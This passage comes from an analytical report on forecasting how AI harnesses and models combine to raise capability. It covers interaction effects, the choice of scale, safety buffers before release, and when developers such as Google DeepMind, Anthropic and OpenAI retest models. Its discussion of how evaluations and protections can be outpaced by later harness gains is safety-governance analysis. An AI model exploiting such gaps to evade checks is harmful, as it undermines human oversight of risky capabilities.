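| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

Changing only the harness raises the old system's success rate by 15 percentage points, and changing only the model raises it by 20. If the two gains added up, the new system would succeed 55% of the time. It succeeds 70% of the time, and the extra 15 points come from the interaction between the new harness and the new model.

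The harness's share of the 50-point rise depends on the order of the changes. It is 15 points if the harness changes first and 30 if the model does. Reporting the model effect, the harness effect and their interaction separately is clearer than dividing the whole rise between two causes.

An interaction is harder to measure than either effect because it depends on four uncertain success rates. With 100 independent tasks per combination, the 15-point interaction in the example would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 tasks per combination, the margin falls to about nine points. Using the same tasks in all four combinations usually narrows it further.

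### Why the choice of scale matters

Percentage points are only one way to combine the two gains. Another is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The old system's odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The new harness multiplies them by 2.15 and the new model by 2.67, so together they should give

0.25 × 2.15 × 2.67 ≈ 1.44

Odds of 1.44 mean a success rate of about 59%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so statisticians call this adding log-odds. The table compares four ways to predict the new system's result.

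| Method | Predicted success | Left over as interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply failure rates | 51% | 19 points |
| Add percentage points | 55% | 15 points |
| Add log-odds | 59% | 11 points |
| Multiply success rates | 70% | none |

The last row fits exactly, which could happen if each task has two stages: the harness finds the right files, then the model writes a correction. Suppose the old harness finds the files 40% of the time and the new one 70%. Given the right files, the old model succeeds 50% of the time and the new one always does. Multiplying these rates gives all four results in the example. The model and the harness are strong complements, as in Kremer's chain of tasks, yet they show no interaction on this scale.

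Multiplying failure rates makes sense when each improvement fixes the same share of failed tasks whether or not the other is made. A forecaster who knows how the parts work together can choose the scale that fits.

The scale matters even more when someone extends a trend. For another upgrade as large as the last, adding percentage points would predict a success rate of 120% and multiplying success rates would predict 245%, both of which are impossible. Using log-odds would predict about 96%. Log-odds are a reasonable default when nobody knows the mechanism, but the tester should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four success rates so that others can try a different scale.

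### Errors to avoid

The most common risk is counting harness gains twice. Suppose the best score on an index has risen by 14 points a year, nine from better models and five from better harnesses. A forecaster who adds five points a year "for integration" predicts a rise of 57 points over three years instead of 42, because the trend already includes the harness gains. Forecasts based on the Epoch index run this risk because it combines scores from models in harnesses. Adjusting such a trend is justified only if the forecaster expects harnesses to improve faster or slower than they did in the past. But a trend for models in one unchanged harness leaves out later harness gains, so the forecaster needs to add them.

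The opposite error is to judge a future system by how its model performs in today's harness. In the example, the new model would score 40% in the old harness but will reach 70% once the new harness exists. Davidson and colleagues note that prompting for step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more, and that some techniques work only once a model is large enough. But the AI-built harnesses described earlier helped the stronger model less. A forecast should therefore include a range for the gain from the next harness instead of assuming it will match the last one's.

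A large gain on one benchmark may also be weak evidence of gains on other work. Davidson and colleagues estimated the combined effect of training on carefully cleaned scientific text and taking a majority vote among answers. It was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 million on one set of hard mathematics problems, but only by six on a set of easier ones. These techniques change more than the harness, and the first figure is implausibly high, but the contrast is still a reason to be wary of generalizing from one benchmark. If a new harness adds 15 points on command-line tasks that make up a fifth of a company's work, and nothing on the rest, its average gain is three points.

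### Leaving room for later improvements

These forecasts matter for safety because a developer has to decide on protections before anyone has built the harnesses people will later use. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, where protections start below the capability level considered dangerous to allow for improvements that arrive after the test.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it completes 60% of a set of hazardous test tasks, and the new model in the example gets the same scores on those tasks. It completes 40% in today's harness, so with no buffer, the company releases it without extra protections. A 15-point buffer, based on the old model's gain from the new harness, would start protections at 45%, so the company would still release the new model without them. The new harness then raises the model's score to 70%. Only a buffer of more than 20 points would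 have triggered the protections in time.

The company could not have measured that 30-point gain in advance, but it could look at how much earlier harnesses added to the newest models at the time and plan for one of the larger gains rather than the average. The buffer should probably be wider for models that anyone can download, because a developer can later add protections to a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people hold.

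A wide buffer applies protections to many models that no harness would ever make dangerous. A buffer of 30 points, for example, covers every model that scores between 30% and 60%. The protections can also add substantial computing overhead. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Choosing the right width has been difficult in practice. Anthropic (2026) describes an early version of its safety policy that included a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It also acknowledged that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Even a sixfold buffer may be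 too small, because Davidson and colleagues found single techniques that improved performance on some tests more than a twentyfold increase in training compute would.

### When do developers test again?

A buffer protects people only until later improvements use it up, so developers also need a rule for when to test again. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts twelve developers with published safety policies. Three of them treat integration differently: Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework*.

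| Document | What prompts a new assessment after release |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A later version of a model with "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", if this could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or internal use of one that poses significantly greater risks |
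| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Among other examples, if "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk" |

Only OpenAI's triggers clearly cover changes around an unchanged model. The Preparedness Framework also covers new agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including important ones that OpenAI uses only internally. But the trigger in the Frontier Governance Framework refers to OpenAI's own systems and doesn't mention, for example, another company connecting the model to its own payment software.

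OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It may skip an update if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed". That wording could be read to exclude a new harness, in which case a model could gain many connections without a new report, unless OpenAI noticed the added risk some other way. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its triggers may change.

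Google DeepMind relies more on testing in advance. It tries to give a model suitable scaffolding and extra computation during tests, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. Its alert thresholds are meant to give warning if a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company may also test more often if the pace of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". The framework includes the buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed, but does not give a general size for it.

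Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A new harness for an existing model does not trigger an extra analysis, so the change could go unexamined for months. However, one threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on integration, because it concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". A company could bring a model closer to that threshold by giving it more access, without improving the model.

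OpenAI's most serious cybersecurity threshold also describes a model with tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached this threshold, which a test of the model without tools could not have established. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

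Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which is part of the code, applies to the most advanced models, not the AI systems built with them, but it calls for assessments to consider the system's architecture, the software that a model may become part of, and the computing power available when the model runs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must test models with state-of-the-art methods for bringing out their abilities. These methods can include scaffolding, tools and extra computation, and should match both the expected use and what potential attackers could do.

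The code therefore asks developers to anticipate integration before release. For later changes, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that follow the code, includes points during development and deployment that trigger a light or full evaluation. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the code, and the framework's trigger for risky integrations applies to models covered by the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by contrast, reviews scientific evidence for governments and cannot require a company to retest anything.

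A measured gain would be a more direct trigger. If a developer sets a buffer of 30 points and a new public harness adds 15 points to a released model's score, half the buffer is gone, even if the developer has changed nothing. The developer could agree in advance to run a full assessment at that point.

### What to watch

The following measurements would help a forecaster decide whether to expect more or less from integration. The first four concern capability and cost, and the last three concern risk.

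| Measurement | Raises the forecast | Lowers the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Success of one unchanged model in each year's best harness | Yearly gains grow | Gains shrink soon after release |
| Gap between a simple and an elaborate harness on new, difficult tasks with equal budgets | Wider for newer models | Narrower for newer models |
| Harness gains on tasks its builders never saw | Most of the gain remains | Most of it disappears |
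| Hours to build comparable systems with the same model, including fitting and review | Fall faster as shared parts accumulate | Stay level |
| Share of agents that can read private data, take in outside content and send data out | Rises | Falls as builders restrict access |
| Incidents and near misses per million similar tasks with the same model | Rise as users add connections | Stay level or fall |
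| Harmful actions that get past checks in realistic tests | Rise as agents gain tools | Fall despite the added tools |

The first measurement is probably the best place to start, because the model cannot have caused any of the change. It needs a model with downloadable weights, since a company may update or withdraw a model it hosts. The tasks should stay private so that builders cannot tune their harnesses to them, and the budget should stay fixed.

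Suppose the unchanged model succeeds on 20% of tasks in the first year. If its score then rises to 26%, 34% and 44%, harnesses are adding more points each year, and a forecaster who assumed a constant gain should raise the estimate. If it rises to 26%, 29% and 30%, the yearly gains are shrinking, and the estimate should fall. Neither series by itself shows compounding, because the effort spent on the harnesses may also have changed.

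Incidents per million tasks are the most direct evidence of risk, though heavier use can keep total incidents from falling even when the rate falls. A forecaster should also separate incidents by severity, since a hundred blocked attempts to open a file may matter less than one payment to a stranger.
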